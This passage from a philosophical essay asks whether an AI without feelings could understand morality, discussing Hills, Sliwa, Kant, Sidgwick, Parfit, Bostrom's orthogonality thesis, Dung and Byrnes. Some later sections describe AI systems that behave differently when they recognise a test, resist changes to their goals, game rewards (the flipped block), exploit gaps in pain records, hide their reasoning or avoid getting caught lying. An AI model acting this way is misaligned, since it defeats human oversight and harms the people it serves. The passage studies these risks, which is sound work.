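Other examples are less favourable to the robot. A man with dementia asks every morning where his wife is. If the nurse tells him that she died, he grieves as if for the first time, and by lunch he has forgotten. Suppose the robot can explain why the nurse should stop telling him. It must then judge what she should do if a patient remembers until evening, or if he suspects the truth and becomes frightened when people avoid the question. These judgements depend on how bad grief is compared with fear and confusion, and the patients may not be able to say. If a lack of feeling damages any of the six abilities, it probably damages the fourth, in cases like these.

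An agent could also have all six of Hills's abilities and still not care. A fund manager might explain perfectly why it is wrong to charge desperate patients a hundred times the old price for a drug, yet not treat that as a reason not to do it. The six abilities are therefore only part of what a moral agent needs, which is why Semler treats responsiveness to reasons separately.

Another of Hills's points is a problem for the third-person concept of pain. She argues that a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth because he did not act on the reasons that make it right. If the robot avoids hurting people only because its makers told it that pain is bad, its actions lack moral worth too, and they can have it only if the robot grasps why pain is bad.

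A being without feelings could say that people in pain desperately want the pain to end and can think of little else. Whether this is enough to understand why pain is bad depends on whether pain is bad because people dislike it or, as Kahane thinks possible, because of how it feels.

### Feeling as one route among several

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) argues that Hills ties moral understanding too closely to reasoning. She describes Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing. When asked why something was right, Julie shrugs and says it just was. When a friend wants advice about a quarrelsome relative, she offers no principles but asks questions that make the friend notice what matters. Sliwa thinks Julie understands morality very well, though she would be bad at explaining her judgments and drawing conclusions about abstract cases.

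Sliwa describes moral understanding as the ability to gain moral knowledge when one has the relevant evidence, much as colour vision is the ability to know the colours of things when one sees them. On this account, people gain moral knowledge through perception, imagination, emotion and reasoning rather than through a single sense, and someone whose emotional responses are impaired may compensate by becoming better at reasoning.

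Semler takes this as support, because a robot without feelings would lack only one of several routes to moral understanding. She grants that its grasp of what makes acts wrong might be less rich than ours, but thinks it could still be rich enough for moral agency. However, a person with impaired emotions still has some emotions, and Sliwa does not claim that reasoning alone is enough.

Sliwa's account gives first-hand experience an important place. She quotes George Orwell's description of a hanging in Burma. On the way to the gallows the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell wrote that until then he had never realised what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. Sliwa thinks that Orwell, without hearing any new argument, saw in detail what the execution would end, as someone who looks at a patch of red learns its exact shade and not just that it is red. Orwell also describes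 the prisoner and his escort as men walking together who saw, heard and felt the same world. A robot that felt nothing could record the prisoner's step around the puddle, but it could not think of itself as one of those men.

She adds that part of what makes an act wrong is how the victim experiences it. She finds it plausible that nobody can fully appreciate the shame of a sexual assault survivor without having gone through something similar. If so, the robot is at a disadvantage, but so are most judges and jurors, and we do not conclude that they fail to understand why rape is wrong.

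Another of Sliwa's examples matters more for a machine that learns about morality from what people have written. Before the word "stalking" came into common use in the early 1990s, a victim might know well how someone was wronging her but be unable to convey it to others. A system that had learned only from texts written before 1985 would have found scattered complaints about phone calls and parked cars, most of them describing acts that are harmless on their own. A reader who had once been afraid of someone might have seen more quickly what the complaints had in common. But the system could have read all of them, which no person could, and might have found the pattern first.

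### Refugees and octopuses

Like Véliz, Semler thinks we constantly understand harms we haven't experienced, but she doubts that our own feelings explain how we do it.

Semler argues that having had a milder version of an experience does not guarantee understanding it. In her example, Mel has been sad but has never had depression, and if she tells a depressed friend that she knows what it is like, the friend may well object that she does not. But people who have never been refugees can understand that being a refugee matters morally. A man can understand why the way his company treats women is unjust, and saying that he couldn't would give him an excuse. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who writes that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much,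 not exactly how the hurt feels.

Mel's case shows that having felt ordinary sadness is not enough to understand depression. It may still help, though, and a being that had never felt anything may find depression much harder to understand.

The octopus example does not clearly support Semler either. To find out whether an octopus is in pain, scientists check whether it guards a wound or avoids the place where it got hurt. They chose these signs because they go with pain in humans and other mammals, so human experience plays a part. But a robot could read the scientists' papers and look for the same signs. The example suggests at most that someone who had felt pain had to begin the research.

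Semler herself raises a more serious objection, which is that everyone in her examples is conscious and lacks only a particular experience. Véliz holds that we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, but need not have felt every kind of pain. A person who has never had to flee her country has still been cold and frightened, and has missed people she loved. Since everyone in the examples has the minimum that Véliz requires, the examples cannot show that anyone could understand morality without it.

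### Who has to prove what

Semler responds by asking Véliz's side to explain why that minimum makes the difference. They would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad, without having felt any, is not enough to understand why it is wrong to cause it, and why having felt some pain should help with the rest of morality.

Véliz's side can offer an answer to the first request. If pain is bad because of how it feels, a being that has felt nothing must take the main reason it is bad on trust. The second request is much harder to meet. We learn from a burn about burns, and perhaps about other bodily pains, but very little about why Ruth should deliver the letters or why it would be wrong to rig an election so cleverly that nobody ever noticed. Véliz could say that a being without feelings cannot value anything, including promises and fair elections. But that would be a claim about caring, and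 a being might understand a promise it did not care about.

Semler concludes that the burden of proof is now on those who think moral understanding requires consciousness. She admits that no existing being has the first without the second, so her claim is partly speculative. The lack of examples is only weak evidence against it. Every being known to understand morality also has a spine, and nobody thinks a spine is required. Feeling is more obviously connected to morality than a spine is, but until recently nothing without feelings could even discuss morality.

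Semler is right that a claim as general as Véliz's needs an argument, but she has not shown that her robot is possible. She has shown only that we can describe the abilities of a moral agent without mentioning feeling. Those abilities could still depend on feeling, just as a candle flame depends on oxygen even if we can describe what the flame does without mentioning it.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) makes the smaller, more defensible claim that an AI system can reason morally without any experience, by forming rules, checking them for consistency and generalising from principles. It counts these operations as genuine reasoning because of how they work. It leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility requires consciousness, so Véliz could accept its position.

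The burden of proof also depends on what someone proposes to do. The lack of proof that a new bridge design will fail is no reason to drive across the bridge. Anyone who wants to put a particular machine in charge of a hospital needs evidence that it understands what it is doing, whoever has the burden in the philosophical debate.

### Persons without sentience

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use political philosophy to reach a conclusion like Semler's. They start from John Rawls, who held that citizens are free and equal because they have two "moral powers". The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. Rawls counted anyone with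 both powers as a full member of society in questions of political justice.

A machine without feelings could plausibly understand and apply principles of justice, but acting *from* them seems to require the right inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that Rawls was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them, and so needed a commitment that would survive a change in the balance of power. They argue that a machine could have such a commitment without feeling anything. They suggest testing a system in simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, to see whether it applies the same principles in both positions. They note that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently in real life.

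Howells-Whitaker and Lazar illustrate the second power with an artist who lives for her work and does not care whether she is happy. Her conception of the good does not include pleasant experiences, and a machine might similarly devote itself to science. One could object that the artist at least feels something when her work goes well, whereas nothing can be good or bad for the machine. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that it would be paternalistic to tell an agent that the goals it has chosen cannot be good for it. But overruling someone about what is good for her is paternalistic only if something can be good for her, and the objector doubts that anything can be good for the machine.

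Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call the idea that only conscious beings really understand justice "champagne understanding", as if the machine's version were an equally good sparkling wine from the wrong region. They ask what conscious understanding would add to fair cooperation. Machines might work alongside people, scrupulously keep to fair terms and help to produce a large surplus, only for the people to refuse them a share because they have no inner experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that nobody could justify this refusal to the machines on terms that they could reasonably accept.

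Their argument is political in Rawls's sense, which limits what it can establish. Rawls wanted principles that people with very different religions and philosophies could all accept. His conception of a person therefore takes no side on disputed questions such as what understanding and desire are, including whether understanding requires sentience. Véliz could agree that a state should treat such a machine as a person and still deny that the machine understands why pain is bad.

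Leaving sentience out may also be less neutral than it seems. Citizens who believe that only feeling beings can have claims on others would have to share wealth and power with systems they regard as appliances. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not want to give artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans, partly because nobody knows how many votes to give a system that can copy itself at will. They also consider it defensible to abandon Rawls's conception of a person to exclude such machines, as Lazar briefly proposed in 2023.

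They do not think any current system has the two powers. They think language models already analyse moral questions well but are "deeply inconstant" in acting on the answers.

### How much understanding is enough

Ordinary adults, including foolish and selfish ones, are moral agents. Semler says that a moral agent does not need a correct moral theory, and she suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar likewise require only abilities roughly comparable to an ordinary human's. If they are right, a superintelligence without feelings could be a moral agent and still accept the transplant argument, as some human philosophers do.

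A hospital would not let a randomly chosen adult decide who gets its last dose of a drug. Sliwa gives the example of a single dose of an untested Ebola treatment, which could go to an American who caught the disease while volunteering or to a local doctor. She thinks that if we can know the right answer at all, we can know it only through careful reflection. A superintelligence might reflect better than any ethics committee, because it could trace more consequences and compare the case with more precedents. It would hardly matter that the superintelligence had never felt ill, since both patients have the same disease.

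Some newborn babies will die without months of painful treatment that has a small chance of success. The machine would be at more of a disadvantage in deciding whether to treat such a baby than in deciding about the Ebola drug, because it has no pain of its own to extrapolate from. It could therefore deserve our trust about the drug before it deserved our trust about the baby, even if its status as a moral agent stayed the same. Being a moral agent also wouldn't settle whether it should make the decision, as Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*.

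People would also need a way to tell when to trust the machine. Hills notes that there are no accredited moral experts, though we only need someone who is right about the question at hand. Sliwa points out that recognising a good adviser takes some moral competence. People can check the machine's answers against what they already know, but only in easy cases.

An example that Hills takes from the philosopher Karen Jones suggests how trust could develop anyway. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it. The women he knows sometimes call a man sexist when Peter cannot see why. In some of the subtler cases he saw that they were right once they explained their reasons, and Jones thinks he should also take their word when he still cannot see it. A machine could earn trust in the same way if people who at first rejected its moral judgements often came to agree with them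 after hearing its reasons. They would have to be sure that it had shown them something true and had not merely persuaded them, and it is harder to be sure of this with a superintelligence than with Peter's friends.

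## The view that reason finds moral truth and emotion often hides it

Semler claims only that a being without feelings could understand morality well enough to be a moral agent. Moral rationalists make the stronger claim that reason alone can discover what is right, and some add that feelings mostly get in its way. If they are correct, a machine that felt nothing might judge the transplant case better than any surgeon.

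### A law for every rational being

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave this view its most influential form. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he wrote that moral philosophy "does not borrow the least thing from the knowledge of man himself". He thought that a rule that holds only because of how humans happen to feel may be useful but is not a moral law, so the command not to lie binds every being that can reason. Hume had told Hutcheson that a morality based on reason would be the same for all rational beings, and Kant accepts that consequence. On his view, the egg-laying species would not be excused because it feels nothing when hatchlings starve.

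Kant held that we may act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that we could at the same time will to be a universal law. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he never will. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get the loan. He can't consistently will both his plan and a world in which everyone follows it. The lender's feelings play no part in this argument, so a machine without feelings could apparently follow it.

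Kant also describes a holy will, such as God's, which is under the same moral law as humans but already wills whatever reason requires, so it needs no commands and the word "ought" does not apply to it. A nurse who is tempted to take a patient's money, by contrast, has to tell herself that she ought not to. A machine that is never greedy, frightened or vain would be free of those temptations, as a holy will is, but it might not will what reason requires. If its only goal were to sell advertising, it could deceive its customers without being tempted to.

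Kant thought that humans, however, could not do without feeling entirely. His 1797 book *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* lists moral feeling, along with conscience and love of other people, among the things that make the mind receptive to duty. He says that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead. The relation between moral feeling and respect for the moral law is less clear. *Kant on moral feeling and respect* points out that Kant earlier seemed to treat the two as the same, but discusses them separately in this book.

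Kant insists that moral feeling gives us no knowledge. He objects to calling it a moral "sense" because we learn about objects through our senses but not through this feeling. It is our response to a law that reason has already supplied. On Kant's theory, a machine without moral feeling could still work out what is right, but it is unclear what would move it to follow the law. Humans are moved through feeling, and a holy will does not need to be moved because it cannot will the wrong thing. A machine that has no feelings but might still will the wrong thing fits neither description.

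### Kantian rules without a Kantian agent

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, tries to apply Kant's test to AI without settling whether a machine could be the kind of agent he had in mind. She thinks it could not, because Kant's moral agents give the law to themselves, while an AI system gets its rules from its programming and data. But a child may tell the truth because her parents do, before she understands why honesty matters. Sanwoolu proposes that AI systems could likewise be morally constrained without being morally accountable. Before acting, a system would state its maxim and check whether everyone could act on it.

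Sanwoolu uses only the universal law test, because Kant's other versions of the categorical imperative refer to rational humanity and the will. One of them forbids treating a person merely as a means. She argues that nothing is lost, since Kant regarded the versions as equivalent. John Harris's "survival lottery" (1975) makes this doubtful. In the lottery, a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed whenever that person's organs could save two or more others. Everyone could live under this rule without defeating its purpose, and most people would have a better chance of reaching old age. The rule therefore seems to pass the universal law test, at least if we apply the test as mechanically as a computer might, yet it clearly treats the person chosen merely as a means.

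Another difficulty is that the test has to be applied to a maxim, and whoever writes the maxim has to know which facts to include. Sanwoolu discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing someone pain is wrong, but perhaps not if the pain is a legal punishment. If the court convicted an innocent person, it is wrong after all. Sanwoolu answers, following recent interpreters of Kant, that we use practical judgement to decide which facts belong in the maxim. For example, someone who has promised Toby $5,000 starts with the maxim that one ought to keep promises. She then notices that she made the promise under duress, and revises the maxim to allow for that.

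Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, have a mechanism that does the same job, called self-attention. It lets them weigh how each word in a passage bears on the others, so the word "duress" can change how a model treats the word "promise". But training on text teaches a model which words help to predict other words. Whether those words also matter morally depends on the text and on any later training.

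Her trial of Google's Gemini illustrates the problem. She told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked it to apply Kant's universal law test. Gemini described Harry's maxim as using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and concluded that he had acted unethically. When she asked for other possible maxims, it suggested that Harry could not afford a better oven, and called that case "trickier". Newer models would probably bring up Harry's budget sooner. Still, the verdict changed with the description of what he was doing, and the test provides no rule for choosing a description.

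D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that following moral rules well may not make a machine safe either. One topic of the paper is anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. Every life contains some suffering, so a machine that took a ban on causing harm strictly enough might conclude, without any error in its logic, that humans should stop reproducing.

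### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looks for moral principles as evident as the axioms of mathematics. He starts with a single life, arguing that an hour of pain next year is no less important than an hour of equal pain today merely because it comes later. He then finds it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at some part of it. He deduces from these two claims that each of us ought to give other people's good as much weight as our own.

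Few moral rules meet Sidgwick's standard. He says that "I ought to keep my promises" is not self-evident to him, even if it is true. On his view, Ruth's duty to deliver the letters needs justification from something more basic.

Sidgwick never managed to refute the egoist, who holds that the only rational aim is one's own good. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) argues that an evolutionary explanation undermines the authority of egoism but not that of impartial benevolence. In their 2014 book, which Schultz reviews in *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer describe reason as the ability to reject arbitrary distinctions and understand self-evident moral truths, as well as to draw valid inferences. By that definition, a superintelligence that argued validly from a bad moral premise would not be reasoning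 perfectly.

But rationalists disagree about what reason requires. De Lazari-Radek and Singer are act utilitarians, who think the right act is whichever produces the most well-being. Given Thomson's stipulations, that view seems to commit them to the operation. Kant would forbid it because it uses the young man merely as a means. Both sides appeal to reason rather than to sympathy for the patients, so removing emotion does not settle their disagreement.

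De Lazari-Radek and Singer also defend what Sidgwick called esoteric morality, the idea that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. The transplant example assumes such secrecy. A hospital system that accepted the idea might have a moral reason to hide how it reached its decisions. Bernard Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objects that Sidgwick's standpoint requires people to detach their theory from the dispositions that make up their moral character. A machine might do this more easily than a person, which is a concern if those dispositions are what stop a surgeon from operating.

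A weaker principle is much harder to reject. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) imagines two acts that involve the same injustice and differ only in that one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the act that produces more. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether to operate on the young man, because operating and not operating differ in much more than the happiness they produce.

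### A dispassionate observer

Another proposal is that an act is right if someone with perfect information and no bias would approve of it. Roderick Firth developed this view in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, has no personal interest in the outcome, and is consistent and dispassionate. It can also picture all the facts and the consequences of every possible act as vividly as if it were perceiving them.

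Firth's observer is "dispassionate" only in the sense that it lacks emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred. In other respects it is psychologically normal. An act is right or wrong because of how this observer would react to it, so a superintelligence with no reactions would not qualify, even though it might seem the best candidate. A machine that had never felt pain might also fail to imagine a burn as vividly as Firth requires, even if it knew every fact about burns.

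In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe thinks that Firth's observer is too remote from us. Firth said that any plausible description of it would partly describe God. We cannot easily know how such a being would react, or why its reactions should bind us. Ben-Moshe prefers the impartial spectator of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. We see ourselves judged by other people, notice that some of them are ignorant or biased, and learn to imagine a well-informed third person with no connection to either side.

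Smith's spectator feels sympathy without favouritism, but it can still inherit its society's blind spots. A spectator among slaveholders might weigh interests fairly but count only those of free people. Ben-Moshe argues that true impartiality removes this limit too. A machine could make that correction quickly if something led it to ask who had been left out.

### Agony on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a man who reasons consistently and still seems to have gone badly wrong. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about those that will occur on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will be real and that he will feel it, and he doesn't think Tuesdays are special. When Tuesday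 comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

We can write down his preferences as a simple rule: multiply each future pain by 0 if it falls on a Tuesday and by 1 if it doesn't, and choose the lowest total. Agony rated 10 on Tuesday then scores 0, and a sting rated 1 on Wednesday scores 1, so he chooses the agony. Because the rule gives every option a single number, his preferences at any one moment are consistent, and he can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Parfit still calls him irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

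One could object that he is inconsistent over time. On Sunday he might pay $10 to swap a sting on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning pay another $10 to swap back. He would be $20 poorer and have the appointment he started with. But the inconsistency disappears if we suppose that he does not care about Tuesday's pain on Tuesday either.

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street replies that such a man is not obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. If his preferences change at midnight, his Sunday self and his Tuesday self have conflicting aims, and the case no longer involves a single person with an odd preference. If he stays indifferent all through Tuesday, he may be like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals and hardly suffers, because the sensation does not trouble him. Street concludes that what matters to someone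 depends on that person's own attitudes, and that a truly coherent eccentric need not be making a mistake.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Street has changed the example. If the man in her version were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. He is sensibly choosing days on which pain will not make him suffer. To test whether he is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering next Tuesday, with his brain manipulated so that he believes it is Wednesday and suffers fully. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

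A machine could acquire a preference like this by accident. If the nurses in a hospital did not record pain ratings on Sundays, a system that learned to minimise recorded pain might schedule the most painful procedures for Sundays. Its choices would be consistent. If reasoning only means drawing valid inferences, becoming more intelligent would not correct the preference and might make the system better at acting on it. But if reasoning also includes noticing that a distinction is arbitrary, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer think, a better reasoner would see the problem. Street could still say that a system which really cared only about the other six days was not mistaken by its own standards, even though the patients would have good reason to stop it.

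The system could also remove the arbitrary distinction by ignoring pain on all seven days. Ruling this out requires the further premise that pain matters, which does not follow from a ban on arbitrary distinctions. Sidgwick's principle has the same gap, because it covers how to weigh one person's good against another's but not what is good for either person.

### When feelings mislead

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy, or sharing other people's feelings, makes us judge badly. He compares it to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. If a vaccine makes one little girl seriously ill, we can imagine her pain and her parents' fear, and we may want to stop the vaccinations. We cannot feel for the larger number of children who would die without the vaccine, because nobody knows which children they would be.

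Bloom cites an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment, and could move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those who had tried to imagine how she felt. A hospital system without affective empathy would presumably have kept the list in its original order.

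Fear and anger can lead soldiers to harm civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire on a family whose car does not slow down. A robot with no need to protect itself could wait until the car was clearly a threat. Arkin also cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels. Stress can also make people ignore information that contradicts their expectations. Arkin thinks this was one reason the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

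These are good reasons to want less fear, anger and favouritism in whoever makes such decisions, but they do not show that feeling nothing would be best. A patient gets better when a fever falls from 40°C to 37°C, but it doesn't follow that 30°C would be better still. The calmer soldiers in the survey still had feelings, presumably including some pity for civilians, and Batson's objective participants still had ordinary concern for sick children.

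Some emotions also prevent killing. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell once had an enemy soldier in his sights. The soldier was half-dressed and running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow creature and not a Fascist. The laws of war would have allowed the shot, so a robot that only obeyed them might have taken it.

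Bloom and Arkin both keep some of what emotions do. Bloom recommends what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about people without sharing their pain. Arkin gave his design a variable that works like guilt. It rises when the robot causes more damage than predicted, and as it rises the robot loses the use of one class of weapon after another. This is at most a functional emotion, but Arkin added it to improve the robot's conduct.

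### First premises without feeling

A rationalist who wants to exclude emotion altogether has to explain how anyone knows the first moral premises. If no "ought" follows from facts alone, more facts will not supply those premises. Sidgwick answers that we can see that some principles are true by thinking about them clearly, just as we see that adding equals to equals gives equal totals.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer support this with an example from Parfit. When an argument is valid and its premises are true, we ought to accept its conclusion. This "ought" does not seem to rest on sympathy or anger, and anyone who tried to prove it would already be relying on it. So if a machine can know anything by reasoning, it seems to know at least one "ought" without feeling. However, nobody can reason at all without relying on that rule, whereas an egoist can reason perfectly well and still reject impartial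 benevolence.

Obviousness is also weak evidence of truth, since people have found many false things obvious. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore say that an intuition is most reliable if it survives careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if nothing except its truth plausibly explains why people believe it. A superintelligence's agreement would not be independent if it had learned ethics from human books, including Sidgwick's, even though it would seem to be an excellent additional judge.

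Human experts disagree too. Sidgwick claims it is not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, but Crisp suspects most rational people would reject this. Crisp now thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when they find that equally capable colleagues disagree with them. Hauskeller (2015), in a blog post on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's paper, objects that they simply assume the reasoning behind impartial benevolence leads to truth, when someone may reach a principle by reasoning rather than instinct and still be wrong.

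The premise that agony is bad is especially awkward for a rationalist who excludes feeling. De Lazari-Radek and Singer find it most plausible that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves, and people presumably know that agony is not one of those states because they have felt pain. A rationalist can accept this, treat the feeling as evidence, and use reason to decide what follows. A machine that had never felt anything could get the same evidence from people's reports, as a blind person can learn astronomy. Although it would have learned the premise from people who had suffered, it might apply it more impartially than they would.

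## The view that it would know what is right and not care

A machine that had learned from people's reports that agony is bad might still do nothing to prevent it. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to fail in this way. They think the system could answer moral questions as well as anyone, but that its answers might have little or no influence on its behaviour.

### The amoralist

Some people may be like this too. Philosophers use the term "amoralist" for someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but has no inclination at all to avoid it. The fund manager who can explain why it is wrong to overcharge desperate patients, but does not treat that as a reason against doing it, is an amoralist. This is different from weakness of will, because a weak-willed manager would want to keep the price down but give in to greed.

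Philosophers disagree about whether an amoralist is possible. Internalists hold that anyone who really judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat moved not to do it. Hume relies on this view when he argues that morality moves people but reason alone does not. Externalists hold that moral judgements move only people who also want to do what is right, or who care about something that morality protects.

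David Brink, an externalist, argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we can imagine the amoralist without contradiction. Internalists often answer that when the fund manager calls the price wrong, she means only that other people call it wrong, much as an atheist can tell you which foods a religion forbids. But suppose she also argues that a kind of loan everyone accepts is wrong, and gives good reasons. She can't be reporting common opinion, because she disagrees with it. An internalist can still insist that this is not a moral judgement, but that begins to look like a decision about how to use the phrase "moral judgement".

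Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) by asking what happens when good people change their minds. If a friend convinces a good woman that she ought to vote for a different party, she will normally become inclined to vote for it. The externalist has to explain this by saying that she wants to do whatever is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith thinks this gets good people wrong, because they care directly about things like fairness and their friends' welfare. He may be right about people, but the desire he objects to might suit a machine well. A hospital would be glad to have a system that wanted to do whatever was right and changed its plans when shown that it was mistaken, though someone would first have to give the system that desire.

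Smith's internalism also allows exceptions. A severely depressed man may judge that he ought to visit his daughter and feel no pull to go, so Smith claims only that moral judgements move people insofar as they are practically rational. This claim doesn't exclude an amoralist superintelligence, even an extremely rational one, if practical rationality only means choosing effective means and having consistent preferences. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays can be rational in that sense.

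Much of this dispute is about what counts as a moral judgement, which makes little difference to the patients. If a machine predicted every moral verdict correctly and ignored them all, internalists would say it had made no moral judgements and externalists would say it may have made thousands, but it would treat the patients the same way. The dispute matters more if we can learn from it whether such a machine could exist. The usual human evidence on that question comes from psychopaths, who can often say which acts are wrong.

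### Any goal at any level of intelligence

In 2003, Bostrom treated moral thinking and motivation as separate. He held that however well a superintelligence thought about ethics, its designers would still have to specify its motives. He thought a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel. He also thought one could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal.

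Bostrom later turned this idea into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely a harmful one is.

Under the thesis, the paperclip machine could understand ethics. It would study moral philosophy if doing so helped it make more paperclips, for example if a steel company sold wire only to customers who passed an exam in the subject.

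Still, intelligence and morality seem to be connected. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) discusses Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But Einstein was Jewish, and the government dismissed many other Jewish scientists from their posts in 1933, so they had strong reasons besides moral insight to oppose Hitler. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported him enthusiastically.

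Müller and Cannon, whom Dung also discusses, raise a better objection. They point out that people can ask whether their own goals are reasonable and morally defensible. A superintelligence should be able to do this at least as well, so one might expect it to give up paperclips for something better.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a machine knowing which final goal is morally right and being able to adopt it. But the machine usually has no reason to do so from the standpoint of its current goal. If you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to lose that desire, because you might then join the opposing team. Similarly, a machine that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, because it would otherwise make fewer. Dung claims only that this holds in most situations. If a philanthropist credibly promised to make a trillion paperclips once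 the machine adopted the morally right goal, adopting it might be the best way to get paperclips.

### If there are moral facts

A moral realist, who thinks that there are objective moral facts, can combine realism with internalism to argue that a superintelligence would behave well.

1. There are objective moral facts.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who judges that an act is wrong is moved not to do it.
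4. Therefore a superintelligence would be moved not to do what is wrong.

Dung considers an objection of this kind and rejects it. Realism alone would not establish the conclusion, because an amoralist can know moral facts. Even with the third premise, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because most internalists claim only that moral judgements provide some motivation. A surgeon who judges that she ought to admit a mistake may feel some motivation to do so and still hide it. Similarly, a paperclip machine might be slightly reluctant to melt down the hospital's beds and do it anyway.

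Internalism also doesn't settle what happens when a machine starts out without the motive. If everyone who judges that killing is wrong is moved not to kill, such a machine might acquire the motive, or it might never make the judgement. A machine that never made the judgement could still know that people would condemn a killing, and that they would still condemn it after they learned all the facts. It would use this knowledge to predict what they would do.

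The realist's best reply is that reasoning can give us new aims directly. Someone who reads about factory farms may stop wanting to eat meat, even though the change serves none of the goals he already had. If he changed because he saw that the animals' suffering mattered, a machine might change in the same way. Dung's argument shows that the machine has no instrumental reason to change its goal, meaning no reason based on its existing goals. A realist thinks there are other reasons, and that a good enough reasoner would respond to them.

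Dung could answer that the reader already cared about animals, or about being a decent person, and only learned something new about farms. It is hard to tell which description is right. For machines, the answer depends on how engineers build them. Dung defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve arbitrary goals, and a system could have that capacity while responding only to instrumental reasons. Such a system would be just as powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

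### Search and imitation

Dung gives tentative reasons to think that the thesis would hold for a superintelligence built by methods close to today's, especially reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a much stronger claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He argues that unless someone invents a new technique to prevent it, a superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies.

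A system that chose its actions at random would almost certainly never found a successful company or invent a new science, so Byrnes starts from the point that such achievements need an explanation. He thinks only two methods of finding effective actions work in practice. One is to want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about. Byrnes calls this consequentialism, meaning a way of choosing actions rather than the moral theory of the same name. The other is imitation, in which engineers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do and then have it do that.

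On this view, search makes a system ruthless by default because it looks for whatever achieves the objective, including things nobody intended. Byrnes cites a 2020 article by the AI company DeepMind about such cases. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. If the objective is to make people happy, a more capable system might drug them by force. If designers penalise lying, the system may learn to avoid getting caught.

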